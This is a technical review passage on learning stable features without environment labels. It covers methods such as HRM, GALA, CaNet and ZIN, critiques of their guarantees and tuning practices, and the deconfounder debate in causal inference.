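Recorded environments can be too coarse to expose every spurious feature. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, give the example of telling cats from dogs in photographs that also show a background and the photographer's signature. In each of two environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass, but the relation between animal and signature reverses from one environment to the other. Comparing the environments exposes the signature but not the background. Separating the 10% of exceptions within each environment would expose the background too.

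Their method, heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM), looks for such hidden divisions by repeating three steps:

1. Cluster the examples by how the label depends on the features currently considered spurious. In the first round, these are all the features.
2. Treat the clusters as environments, and select features that predict the label well and whose loss has similar gradients in every cluster.
3. Consider the remaining features spurious, and return to step 1.

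Each cluster has its own regression $f_j$ of the label on the supposedly spurious features $\psi$. The clustering fits all $K$ regressions and the cluster shares $\pi_j$ together, by minimizing

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log \sum_{j=1}^K \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}\big(y_i;\, f_j(\psi_i), \sigma^2\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(y; m, \sigma^2)$ is the normal density with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. An example then belongs to a cluster with a probability that depends on how well the cluster's regression predicts its label.

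HRM assumes that the relation between the spurious features and the label varies strongly across the hidden environments, and that the stable features determine the label up to independent noise. It makes no assumption about which features a network learns first. The theory shows separately that the method selects the right features if it is given suitable environments, and that some optimal split excludes all the spurious features if it is given the right ones. It does not guarantee that the loop reaches the right answer when it starts with neither suitable environments nor the right features.

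In one simulation, Liu and colleagues drew 95% of the training data from an environment with a positive spurious correlation and 5% from one where it was negative. The largest error over ten test environments was 0.608 for ERM, 0.613 for EIIL, 0.472 for IRM with environment labels and 0.465 for HRM. In another, the label generated the spurious feature, with a strength that weakened from one environment to the next. The table gives errors in the training environment where the spurious feature was most useful and the test environment where it was least useful:

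| Method | Training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.290 | 0.689 |
| EIIL | 0.075 | 1.884 |
| IRM with environment labels | 0.306 | 0.392 |
| HRM, one round | 1.060 | 1.430 |
| HRM | 0.317 | 0.320 |

EIIL's results are what one would expect if it had kept the spurious feature and dropped most of the stable ones. A feature generated by the label also contains the label's noise, so this simulation violates HRM's assumption about noise. HRM still did well, but it needed the repeated rounds, since after one round it did worse than ERM in the test environment.

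HRM selects among given variables, so it suits tabular data better than images. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends HRM to learned features. Like HRM, it clusters the examples by how the label depends on the features treated as spurious.

### GALA's assistant model

GALA, which Chen and colleagues designed for graph data such as molecules, also starts from a model's mistakes. It trains an assistant model, by default with ERM, and divides the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. A second network then looks for a subgraph of limited size that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. In practice, GALA pulls together the representations of graphs that have the same label but different assistant predictions, and pushes apart the representations of graphs that have different labels but the same prediction.

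For example, suppose graphs are labeled by whether they contain a house-shaped or a ring-shaped piece, and houses usually occur with a grid. The assistant learns to predict "house" whenever a graph contains a grid. Graphs with a house and a grid then fall into the group it predicts correctly, and graphs with a house but no grid fall into the group it predicts incorrectly, so these two sets of graphs share only the house.

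GALA's guarantee assumes variation sufficiency (every spurious subgraph's relation to the label changes between some training environments) and variation consistency (the same subgraph is the better predictor in all training environments), both described earlier.

On the two-piece graphs, GALA did much better than the other methods when the spurious piece was the stronger predictor. The table gives test accuracies in percent. The column headings show how strongly each piece agreed with the label in training:

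| Method | Stable 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Stable 0.8, spurious 0.7 | Stable 0.8, spurious 0.9 | Stable 0.7, spurious 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.33 | 75.65 | 51.37 | 42.73 |
| EIIL | 76.98 | 74.25 | 51.45 | 39.71 |
| MoleOOD (infers environments) | 49.93 | 49.85 | 38.49 | 34.81 |
| CIGA (GALA's predecessor) | 84.03 | 83.21 | 57.87 | 43.62 |
| GALA | 84.27 | 83.65 | 76.42 | 72.50 |

When the stable piece was the stronger predictor, GALA did only slightly better than a network of the same design trained by ERM.

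Chen and colleagues also tested GALA on more realistic data. In six data sets, the task was to predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. The other two contained coloured digits converted to graphs, and sentences whose sentiment the network had to classify. The scores are AUC times 100 for the molecules and accuracy in percent for the rest:

| Data set | ERM | Best other method | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|
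| EC50, new assays | 76.42 | 77.14 | 77.56 |
| EC50, new molecular scaffolds | 64.56 | 65.41 | 66.28 |
| EC50, new molecule sizes | 61.61 | 64.10 | 64.25 |
| Ki, new assays | 74.61 | 75.25 | 77.92 |
| Ki, new molecular scaffolds | 69.38 | 72.01 | 73.17 |
| Ki, new molecule sizes | 76.63 | 76.68 | 77.40 |
| Coloured digits | 21.56 | 50.26 | 68.94 |
| Sentence sentiment | 81.54 | 83.31 | 83.60 |

GALA had the best score on all eight data sets. Its average score was 7.9 points higher than ERM's, but most of this difference came from the coloured digits. On the other seven data sets, the average difference was 2.2 points, and on two of the molecule data sets the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

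These results do not show that inferred groups are better than recorded environments, because Chen and colleagues gave IRM two random halves of the training data as environments, a split that carries no useful information. Yet Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that environment labels are commonly available for graph data, including the benchmark that supplied the molecule data. They argue that meeting the assumptions of label-free methods may be harder than obtaining labels.

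### Testing the consistency condition

Variation consistency does not rule out the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, although Chen and colleagues state that it does. Processes A and B satisfy both of GALA's conditions and still produce the same data.

The same ambiguity arises in any pool of two-piece graphs where the pieces have different error rates, both above zero. If the rates are 0.25 and 0.15, for example, the first piece could be stable while the second varies between 0.14 and 0.16, or the second could be stable while the first varies between 0.24 and 0.26. Both explanations satisfy the two conditions. Variation consistency excludes pools where the pieces are equally reliable, but in the remaining pools it does not determine which piece is stable.

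The guarantee, Theorem 4.1, therefore needs a further assumption, which is its third premise. Given the label, the spurious subgraphs in one of the two groups that the assistant creates must contain no information about those in the other. The proof in the appendix also assumes that the spurious subgraph is the better predictor in one group and the stable subgraph in the other. Chen and colleagues say that variation sufficiency implies the third premise, but variation sufficiency only describes the hidden environments, and the groups depend on what the assistant has learned.

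In the counterexample, an assistant trained by ERM follows $X_2$ under both processes. $X_2$ therefore matches the label in every example the assistant gets right and in none that it gets wrong, while $X_1$ matches it 75% of the time in both groups. The relation that changes between the groups is the spurious one under process A, as the proof requires, but the stable one under process B. GALA would choose $X_1$ in both cases, as EIIL does. An assistant that followed $X_1$ would lead to the opposite choice, so picking the right assistant requires knowing which feature is spurious.

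### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) creates environments by transforming the training data. The method, UAED, learns a probability distribution over the transformations while it trains the predictor. On digits rotated by up to 180 degrees, UAED's worst accuracy over the test angles was 94.2%, compared with 65.8% for IRM trained on two angles. On Colored MNIST, UAED reached 72.3%, compared with 66.8% for IRM.

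The user has to specify the family of transformations, which Matymov and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. For Colored MNIST, the transformation changes how strongly colour is related to the label, so the user has already identified colour as spurious. Someone with that knowledge could also recolour the digits at random.

EIIL looks for groups that maximize the invariance penalty, while UAED minimizes the penalty over both the predictor and the environments. This favours environments in which the penalty is easy to reduce, so another term keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting one. Without this term, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 67.5%. The main text does not explain how the weights of these terms were chosen.

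*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) infers environments for trajectories, such as the recorded motions of a physical system. It jointly assigns trajectories to environments and fits the model's parameters to minimize the overall prediction error, even when the number of environments is unknown. Inferring environments is easier in one respect for trajectories than for labeled images, because a trajectory provides many observations from the same environment and a labeled image provides only one.

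*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) addresses medical data where the hidden environments are scanners or types of imaging. It assumes that no environment information is available in training or testing, because clinical data often lack reliable or relevant environment records. Taken literally, this assumption also rules out tuning a method on images from a new scanner.

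### Environment information in model selection

All these methods have settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or how long to train the reference model. Held-out data from the training environments are a poor guide because they contain the same spurious relations. Researchers therefore often tune on validation data where the spurious relation is weaker or reversed. But they know that these data come from a different environment, so tuning on them uses the kind of information that the method is supposed to do without.

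With a small amount of validation data, comparing two models can show which feature is stable without inferring any environments. Suppose the data come from the test environments of the counterexample, where the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time. Under process A, a model that follows $X_1$ would get about 15 of 20 examples right, and a model that follows $X_2$ would get about 2. Under process B, the first model would get about 2 right and the second about 17.

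The published experiments differ in how much of this information they used:

| Method and data | How the researchers chose the settings |
|---|---|
| EIIL, Colored MNIST | Default settings from the original IRM experiment |
| EIIL, waterbirds | Settings that Sagawa and colleagues had tuned on validation data with more balanced groups |
| EIIL, altered census data | Best of 20 evaluations on the test data |
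| EIIL, online comments | Validation accuracy for the worst-classified group |
| HRM, census income | 100 people sampled from the two training environments |
| GALA, two-piece graphs | Validation graphs with a weaker spurious relation |
| GALA, coloured digits | Validation digits with the colours reversed, as in the test data |

Creager and colleagues call their results optimistic because information about the test distribution is usually unavailable, but they consider the ranking of the methods still meaningful. In their experiment on online comments, the task was to detect toxic comments, and the worst-classified group consisted of comments that mention a particular identity. EIIL raised accuracy on this group from 61.6% to 67.0%, close to the 69.8% reached with known groups. However, tuning on the validation data had selected a reference model that gave every comment the same label. Its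 mistakes were all the comments of one class, so the inferred environments were the two classes, and the improvement came from balancing them rather than from discovering groups of comments.

Chen and colleagues used validation performance to choose GALA's type of assistant, whether to group graphs by the assistant's predictions or by clusters of its representations, the strength of the penalty, and how often to repeat graphs from the smaller group. In the hardest two-piece setting, the spurious piece's agreement with the label was 0.9 in training but 0.7 in validation, no higher than the stable piece's. In the coloured digits, the colour matched the label 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in validation and test. The training data in these two experiments came from a single pooled distribution, so only the validation and test data distinguished the stable feature from the spurious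 one. The other methods used the same validation data, but some had fewer settings to tune.

Tuning on a shifted validation set can also lead to the wrong model. When the colours are reversed, a model that predicts the opposite of the colour scores 90%, compared with 75% for a perfect shape classifier, so tuning would favour the result that LfF produced. Treating the validation set as a second labelled environment and comparing it with the training pool would be safer. Under process A, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both, while colour matches it 85% of the time in the training pool and 10% in the validation set.

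## Do-interventions with an inferred environment

EIIL, HRM and GALA infer groups of examples and look for features whose relation to the label is stable across the groups. Other methods treat the hidden environment $E$ as a confounder of the input and the label. They estimate $E$ from the input and adjust for it with the backdoor formula, using the estimate in place of the missing environment label.

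The main example is CaNet, which Wu and colleagues built to classify the nodes of a network, such as the papers in a citation network or the users of a social network. Nodes often have no environment labels, and Wu and colleagues found that existing labels, such as publication years, may not be informative enough to guide training.

### How CaNet works

The input for a node is its ego-graph $G$, which contains the node, its neighbours up to a few links away, and their features. CaNet assumes that $E$ causes both $G$ and the label $Y$, and that $G$ also causes $Y$. With $E$ recorded, one could use backdoor adjustment and average $P(Y \mid G, e)$ over the environments, weighting each by its share $p_0(e)$. Without such a record, CaNet trains two networks together. An estimator $q(E \mid G)$ gives the probabilities of $K$ pseudo-environments. A predictor $p(Y \mid G, E)$ has $K$ parallel branches,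 or experts, each with its own weights, and the pseudo-environment determines how much each branch contributes. Every layer of the network works as follows:

1. The estimator turns the node's current representation into $K$ probabilities.
2. It adds random noise and converts the result into $K$ weights, which approximates drawing one pseudo-environment at random.
3. Each branch combines the node's representation with those of its neighbours, and the layer adds up the branches' outputs using the weights.

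The training objective, averaged over the training nodes, is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(E \mid G)}\left[\log p(Y \mid G, E)\right] - KL\left(q(E \mid G)\,\|\,p_0(E)\right).$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero only if they are equal. CaNet sets $p_0$ to the uniform distribution, and in practice multiplies the KL term by an adjustable constant. The objective therefore rewards accurate predictions and penalizes pseudo-environments that depend on the input.

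Its connection to the do-intervention is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

$$\log \sum_e p_0(e)\, p(Y \mid G, e) = \log \sum_e q(e \mid G)\, \frac{p_0(e)\, p(Y \mid G, e)}{q(e \mid G)} \;\ge\; \sum_e q(e \mid G) \log \frac{p_0(e)\, p(Y \mid G, e)}{q(e \mid G)}.$$

The right-hand side is the training objective. Wu and colleagues conclude that maximizing it raises a lower bound on $\log p(Y \mid do(G))$ and so guides the network towards stable relations.

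### What the bound can and cannot do

The bound is correct, but it concerns the adjusted prediction of the network itself. Nothing in it makes the network's $p(Y \mid G, e)$ equal to the true probability of $Y$ in a real environment $e$. To see what training favours, fix an input $G$ and average the objective over the labels that occur with it:

$$J(G) = \sum_e q(e \mid G) \sum_y P(y \mid G) \log p(y \mid G, e) - KL\left(q(E \mid G)\,\|\,p_0(E)\right).$$

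By Jensen's inequality again, the inner sum is at most $\sum_y P(y \mid G) \log P(y \mid G)$ for every $e$, with equality only if $p(Y \mid G, e) = P(Y \mid G)$. The KL term can only lower the total, so $J(G)$ never exceeds the best expected log-likelihood that an ordinary predictor can reach. A network attains this maximum by predicting $P(Y \mid G)$ in every pseudo-environment and setting $q$ equal to $p_0$. If $p_0$ is uniform, no other solution attains it. With unlimited data and capacity, maximizing the objective therefore gives $P(Y \mid G)$, even when this differs from $P(Y \mid do(G))$.

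In the earlier example with two equally common environments, adjustment lowers the ordinary prediction for $X = 1$ from 0.75 to 0.55.

| Prediction for $X=1$ in environments 1 and 0 | Estimated probabilities of environments 1 and 0 | Average objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 (ordinary) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.56 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 (adjusted) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.65 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 (true) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.78 |
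| 0.8 and 0.3 (true) | 0.9 and 0.1 (true) | −0.98 |

The ordinary predictor scores highest. The true label probabilities combined with the true environment probabilities score lowest, partly because the KL term lowers their score by 0.37 for recognizing the environment.

A different objective would not solve the problem, because the estimator's only input is $G$. Apart from random noise, its pseudo-environment $\hat E$ depends only on $G$, so $P(Y \mid G, \hat E) = P(Y \mid G)$. Averaging over $\hat E$ with any weights therefore gives $P(Y \mid G)$ again, wherever the terms are defined. A real confounder, by contrast, affects the label in ways that the input does not fully reveal.

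Any gain over ERM must therefore come from the architecture, regularization or limited capacity. For instance, the KL term pushes the network to use all its branches about equally, and the noise makes it harder to rely on any one of them. Both may help generalization, but the derivation gives no reason to expect them to remove the influence of $E$ in particular.

### CaNet's results and ablations

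Wu and colleagues tested CaNet with two standard network designs, GCN and GAT. GAT also learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows results on data from new environments, measured as percent accuracy for the citation networks and AUC times 100 for Twitch, a set of regional social networks. "Best other" is the highest score among the other methods they ran with the same design, excluding ERM.

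| Test data | GCN, ERM | GCN, best other | GCN, CaNet | GAT, ERM | GAT, best other | GAT, CaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.30 | 92.77 | 96.12 | 91.10 | 92.94 | 97.30 |
| Citeseer | 74.93 | 77.28 | 94.57 | 82.60 | 82.77 | 95.33 |
| Pubmed | 81.36 | 84.75 | 88.82 | 84.80 | 85.17 | 89.89 |
| Arxiv, 2014–2016 | 56.33 | 56.79 | 59.01 | 57.15 | 57.40 | 60.44 |
| Arxiv, 2018–2020 | 45.83 | 46.24 | 56.27 | 46.22 | 47.17 | 59.61 |
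| Twitch, ES | 66.07 | 67.50 | 67.47 | 65.67 | 67.41 | 68.08 |
| Twitch, FR | 52.62 | 52.78 | 53.59 | 52.00 | 52.99 | 53.49 |
| Twitch, EN | 63.15 | 63.20 | 64.24 | 61.85 | 63.41 | 63.76 |

The largest improvement on Cora, from 74.30% to 96.12%, depends heavily on the baseline. GAT reached 91.10% with ERM alone, and Mixup, which trains on blended pairs of examples, brought GCN to 92.77%.

The first three data sets also contain no confounding by the environment. Wu and colleagues kept the original papers, labels and features, and added spurious features that a random network computed from the label and a domain number. They used three domains for training and three for testing. Every domain has the same papers with the same labels, so the domain has no effect on the label, and the graph for the spurious features is $Y \to X_2 \leftarrow E$. Backdoor adjustment cannot cut the arrow from $Y$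 to $X_2$, even with the true domain recorded, so the improvement on these data sets must have another cause.

Extra capacity probably explains part of the gain. With GCN, CaNet also raised accuracy on new nodes from the training domains of Citeseer, from 85.76% to 95.18%, even though the spurious features still predict the labels there. But capacity cannot explain the whole gain, because with GAT that accuracy hardly changed (89.02% to 89.57%), while accuracy in new domains rose by almost 13 points.

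Arxiv is a more realistic test. With training papers from 2005 to 2014 and test papers from 2018 to 2020, CaNet beat ERM by 10.4 points with GCN and 13.4 with GAT. Wu and colleagues chose CaNet's settings on validation papers from the training period, so these gains do not come from tuning on shifted data. On Twitch, where region could plausibly affect both the network and the label, CaNet beat ERM by only 1.0 to 2.4 points.

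In the ablations, performance in new environments fell when Wu and colleagues removed the KL term, used one pseudo-environment for all layers, gave all branches equal weight, or replaced the uniform $p_0$ with one estimated from the network's output on random inputs. The inferred weights are therefore useful, but these results fit a causal reading poorly. If $E$ were a single common cause of a node's ego-graph and label, one value per node should be enough, and the correct $p_0$ would be the real frequencies of the environments, which need not be uniform. Wu and colleagues themselves attribute the benefit of separate pseudo-environments for each layer to greater capacity, and that of the uniform $p_0$ to regularization. They varied the number of branches from 2 to 7 but did not test a single branch with otherwise identical layers, which would have shown how much the rest of the architecture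 contributes.

### Swapping the spurious part

Some later methods divide the input into stable and spurious parts and intervene by replacing the spurious part. *Environment-Aware Dynamic Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces EAGLE, which does this for networks that change over time. EAGLE represents each node in several channels, one for each supposed environment, and treats the channels with low variance as invariant. It also learns to generate new environment samples and mixes them with observed ones for the interventions. *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extends EAGLE with a model of how environments change, so that it can generate likely future ones.

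Low variance is a weak sign of invariance because it does not involve the label. In Lin and colleagues' counterexample, both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability in every environment, so they have the same variance, but only one has a stable relation to the label.

DyCIL, from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning*, selects a fixed share of the network's links as the stable part. From the remaining links it infers a distribution of environments and draws samples $e_i$. It then combines the prediction $\hat y_c$ from the stable part with a prediction $\hat y_{e_i}$ from each sample:

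$$\hat y_{do(E=e_i)} = \hat y_c \odot \sigma(\hat y_{e_i}),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\odot$ multiplies the two predictions class by class. The training loss is the ordinary loss of $\hat y_c$, plus the variance of the combined prediction's loss across the samples, plus a KL term for the environment distribution.

The variance term does not measure whether the split is correct. It is zero whenever $\hat y_{e_i}$ is the same for all samples, regardless of which links are treated as stable, and no term in the loss rewards $\hat y_{e_i}$ for predicting the label. The ordinary loss favours whatever predicts best in training, as ERM does. Swapping also has the same weakness as DIR and GREA, because it makes even a reversed split look correct.

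DyCIL still did well in tests. On a network of scientific collaborations, its AUC for predicting links under a shift was 86.5, compared with 85.3 for the best other method and 75.4 for IRM. On a second real network, it scored 85.7 and the best other method scored 86.0. The most direct evidence about what it learns comes from a synthetic network in which a house-shaped pattern of links alone determines the label. As training continued, the links DyCIL selected contained more of the house patterns, and accuracy rose with them. This shows that the method can find the right part when that part fully determines the label, which is easier than when the spurious part predicts better.

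### Prototype dictionaries

Two methods from 2026 represent the hidden environments with a learned dictionary of typical patterns, called prototypes. *CURVE* (Liang, Du and colleagues, 2026) predicts collisions from driving scenes. For each pair of objects in a scene, it compares their relation with each prototype, averages the prototypes weighted by similarity, and adds this average to the representation of the relation. This correction is stronger where the network is less certain.

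These weights depend on the input, so they play the role of $P(e \mid x)$, as in ordinary prediction, whereas backdoor adjustment uses $P(e)$. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the step is not an explicit causal adjustment. They trained CURVE in one driving simulator and tested it on simulated accidents with different weather and maps. Its accuracy on this new data was 68.1%, compared with 64.8% for the method it builds on, and fell to 63.7% without the prototypes. Removing the prototypes also lowered the correlation between predicted and actual collisions, from 0.69 to 0.50 on the original simulator and from 0.35 to 0.26 on the new data. The drop was larger on the original simulator, whereas a component that mainly removed spurious correlations should matter more on the new data.

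Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, classify images of skin lesions. Their network, CausalProto, has one encoder for signs of disease and another for artefacts, and a penalty that pushes the outputs of the two towards independence. For the diagnosis, it combines the disease representation $Z_C$ with each of 50 artefact prototypes $p_m$ and averages the predictions:

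$$\frac{1}{50} \sum_{m=1}^{50} p(Y \mid Z_C, p_m).$$

The weights no longer depend on the input, which is closer to backdoor adjustment. But because the dictionary is the same for every image, the average is a function of $Z_C$ alone, and training on observed labels pushes it towards $P(Y \mid Z_C)$. The method's success therefore depends on whether $Z_C$ leaves out the artefacts. Even if the encoders are independent, an artefact that predicts the label could end up in $Z_C$.

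On three public data sets, the averaging step raised balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies, by 3.5 to 4.0 points. Jia and colleagues used the official training and test splits and did not test on images from a new source. The results therefore show better diagnosis on similar data, but not whether the network's predictions are unaffected by artefacts when their relation to disease changes.

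### The dispute over the deconfounder

Statisticians had already debated whether one can infer a hidden confounder from the causes and then adjust for it. Wang and Blei (2019), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed a method for this, the deconfounder, for outcomes with many possible causes. One of their examples is the effect of each actor on a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder, because action films employ certain actors and tend to earn more than comedies. If nobody recorded the genre, the combinations of actors still contain information about it. The deconfounder uses this information in three steps:

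1. Fit a factor model, in which each film has a hidden variable $Z$ and the appearances of different actors are independent given $Z$.
2. Estimate $Z$ for each film from its cast.
3. Adjust for the estimate as if it were a recorded confounder.

The method assumes that the factor model describes the casts well, which one can check on held-out data, and that no hidden confounder affects only one of the causes. Wang and Blei argued that the second assumption is weaker than the usual assumption of no hidden confounders.

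D'Amour (2019), in *Comment*, replied that these assumptions do not identify the effects. Writing $A$ for all the causes together, one can split the joint distribution into three factors:

$$P(Y, A, Z) = P(A, Y) \cdot P(Z)\,c(Z, A) \cdot c(Y, Z \mid A).$$

Each $c$ describes how two variables depend on each other, apart from their separate distributions. The data determine $P(A, Y)$, and the factor model restricts the middle factor. The last factor describes how the outcome depends on the confounder once the causes are known. The causal effects depend on this factor, but nothing restricts it.

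A small example makes this concrete. Let $A_j = Z + N_j$ for three causes, where $Z$ and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables, and let $S$ be the sum of the causes. Given the causes, $Z$ has mean $S/4$ and variance $1/4$. Now compare two models of the outcome:

- $Y = S/2$ plus noise of variance 2, so each cause has an effect of 0.5.
- $Y = 2Z$ plus noise of variance 1, so no cause has any effect.

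In both models, $Y$ given the causes is normal with mean $S/2$ and variance 2, so the data are identical. The factor model is exactly right in both, and no confounder affects only one cause.

More causes determine $Z$ more precisely, and with 99 causes the standard deviation of $Z$ given the causes is only 0.1. But the model $Y = 2Z$ plus noise then looks the same as one in which each cause has an effect of 0.02. Although the uncertainty about any single cause's effect is now small, raising all 99 causes by 1 would raise $Y$ by 1.98 in the second model and leave it unchanged in the first. We cannot tell from the data which model is right, because almost no examples have high values of all the causes and a low $Z$. D'Amour states the general dilemma that the effects are ambiguous if the causes measure the confounder with error, and overlap fails if they determine it exactly.

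Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, objected that a variable can make the causes independent without being a suitable confounder to adjust for. For example, doctors may prescribe a second medicine to treat a side effect of the first. The side effect could be the variable that accounts for the link between the medicines, but it lies on the path from the first medicine to the outcome, so adjusting for it would distort that medicine's effect. A confounder can also affect several causes without making them dependent. Suppose a confounder is uniform between 0 and 1, one cause depends only on which half of this range it falls in, and another depends only on its position within that half. The two causes are then independent, although the confounder affects both of them and the outcome.

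Wang and Blei's reply, *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), makes the assumptions more precise. The causes must determine the substitute confounder exactly, and the substitute must contain no more information than is needed to make the causes independent. They prove that only one variable can meet these requirements, so if a variable that meets them removes all confounding, alone or together with recorded variables, the substitute must be that variable. They also show that counterexamples from a follow-up by Ogburn and colleagues violate these assumptions. They summarize the method as finding confounders that are "effectively observed" through the causes.

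Wang and Blei's reply makes the theorem valid but narrow. They concede that a confounder determined exactly by the causes violates overlap for the full set of causes, so the identification theorems need further conditions. They also concede that researchers should still try to measure confounders. The assumption that some such variable removes all confounding still cannot be checked. Ogburn and colleagues accept that the approach can work in genetics, where shared ancestry affects many gene variants and the trait under study in the same way.

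The problem is hardest for CaNet, which uses the whole ego-graph both as evidence about the environment and as the variable whose effect it aims to estimate. This corresponds to changing all 99 causes at once. Ogburn and colleagues note similar problems in much other work applying latent-variable models to causal questions. A model with a restrictive enough form will still give a single answer. D'Amour warns that the uncertainty in that answer shrinks with more data, even though other answers fit the data equally well, and recommends checking how the conclusions change under other assumptions about the confounder.

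### Front-door adjustment through style transfer

Front-door adjustment avoids estimating the confounder. It requires a mediator $M$, a variable through which the entire effect of $X$ on $Y$ passes. Nothing may confound $X$ with $M$, and $X$ must block every backdoor path between $M$ and $Y$. Then

$$P(Y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(x')\, P(Y \mid m, x').$$

The inner sum is a backdoor adjustment for the effect of $M$ on $Y$, with $X$ as the recorded variable. The outer sum accounts for the effect of $X$ on $M$.

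For example, keep the two environments from before, with $X = 1$ in 90% of cases in environment 1 and 10% in environment 0, but let $X$ act only through a mediator that matches it 80% of the time, with $P(Y = 1 \mid M, E) = 0.2 + 0.2M + 0.5E$. The observed probability that $Y = 1$ is 0.81 when $X = 1$ and 0.29 when $X = 0$. The inner sum is 0.65 for $M = 1$ and 0.45 for $M = 0$, so

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.61,$$

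and the same calculation gives 0.49 for $do(X = 0)$. The effect is 0.12, and nobody had to record the environment. But the calculation uses cases where $M$ and $X$ differ. If they always matched, the data would contain nothing about $P(Y \mid M = 1, X = 0)$.

Nguyen and colleagues apply the formula to images, with the content of the image as the mediator. An encoder computes the content from the image, so the data contain no case of one image's content paired with another image as $x'$. They create these cases by style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. One of their two techniques gives the image's internal features the mean and spread of those in the style image. The other splits both images into waves, keeps the positions of the content image's waves and mixes the strengths of the waves from both images. In training and at test time, the classifier averages its predictions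 for each original image and for versions of it in the styles of three training images.

The method therefore replaces the missing data with the assumption that content determines the label and that style transfer preserves the content. Accuracy was higher when the style images came equally from each training environment, so the method also benefits from environment labels.

Using both techniques together, the method reached an average accuracy of 86.8% on PACS, compared with 79.5% for ERM. It reached 66.4% on photographs and drawings of household and office objects (ERM 64.2%), and 81.3% on digits from four sources (ERM 73.7%). An ablation on PACS separates the causal formula from the additional images:

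| Use of the restyled images | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| As ordinary extra training data | 84.8% |
| Averaged predictions in training only | 84.9% |
| Averaged predictions in training and testing | 86.8% |

Most of the improvement over ERM comes from the extra images alone. Applying the front-door formula in training adds 0.1 points, and applying it at test time adds another 1.9. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the test-time gain arises because style transfer makes an image in an unfamiliar style resemble the training data. This explanation does not depend on the formula.

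Choosing what to call content also relies on prior knowledge about which features are stable. This choice suits PACS, where a drawing and a photograph of a dog have the same label. On MCOLOR, colour is stable and shape is spurious, so exchanging colours between images would destroy the feature worth keeping.

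## Extra information that makes the hidden environment usable

The impossibility result of Lin and colleagues applies when the data contain only inputs and labels and the SCM could take any form. Real data often include more, such as a date, a location or a record of which examples belong to the same patient. Background knowledge can also narrow down the possible models. Either can be enough to distinguish process A from process B, but each kind of information helps only under certain conditions, and the data can confirm only some of them.

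### A side variable such as time or location

In ZIN, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, a recorded side variable $Z$ takes the place of the missing environment label. A function $\rho$ turns $Z$ into $K$ weights that add up to 1, and the weight $\rho_k(Z)$ is the degree to which an example belongs to pseudo-environment $k$. Let $R$ be the average loss on all the data, and $R_k$ the same average with each example's loss multiplied by $\rho_k(Z)$. ZIN solves

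$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^K \left[ R_k(w \circ \Phi) - R_k(w_k \circ \Phi) \right].$$

Each $w_k$ is a classifier fitted to one pseudo-environment, and the bracket measures how much better it does there than the shared classifier $w$. The maximization finds the split on $Z$ that makes this penalty largest, and the minimization finds a representation that does well even under that split. EIIL also maximizes an invariance penalty, but it can put any example in any group, whereas ZIN always gives two examples with the same $Z$ the same weights.

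Suppose the examples in process A have time stamps, with environment 1 in the first half of the period and environment 2 in the second. With the logistic loss and unlimited data, the loss term is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid \Phi)$, the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once the features are known. The penalty is the further reduction in that uncertainty from also knowing the pseudo-environment.

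| Features used | Loss | Largest penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.693 | 0 |
| $X_1$ | 0.562 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0.423 | 0.0100 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.354 | 0.0085 |

If $\lambda$ is above about 24, $X_1$ alone has the lowest total. Under process B, the same $\lambda$ selects $X_2$. The pooled distribution of the features and the label is the same in both processes, so the choice depends entirely on how their distribution changes over time.

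ZIN needs two conditions:

1. Once the invariant features are known, no split on $Z$ gives further information about the label: $H(Y \mid X_{\text{inv}}, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_{\text{inv}})$ for every $\rho$. This holds if $Y \perp Z \mid X_{\text{inv}}$.
2. For each spurious feature, some split on $Z$ changes its relation to the label, so that $H(Y \mid X_{\text{sp}}^k) - H(Y \mid X_{\text{sp}}^k, \rho(Z))$ is at least some positive constant.

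Lin and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\lambda$, these conditions are enough to select the invariant features from a given list. The proof also assumes that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding another feature to a spurious one never reduces the penalty to zero. The second assumption fails when the invariant features determine the label completely, because no split can then improve the prediction. IRM also fails in this case.

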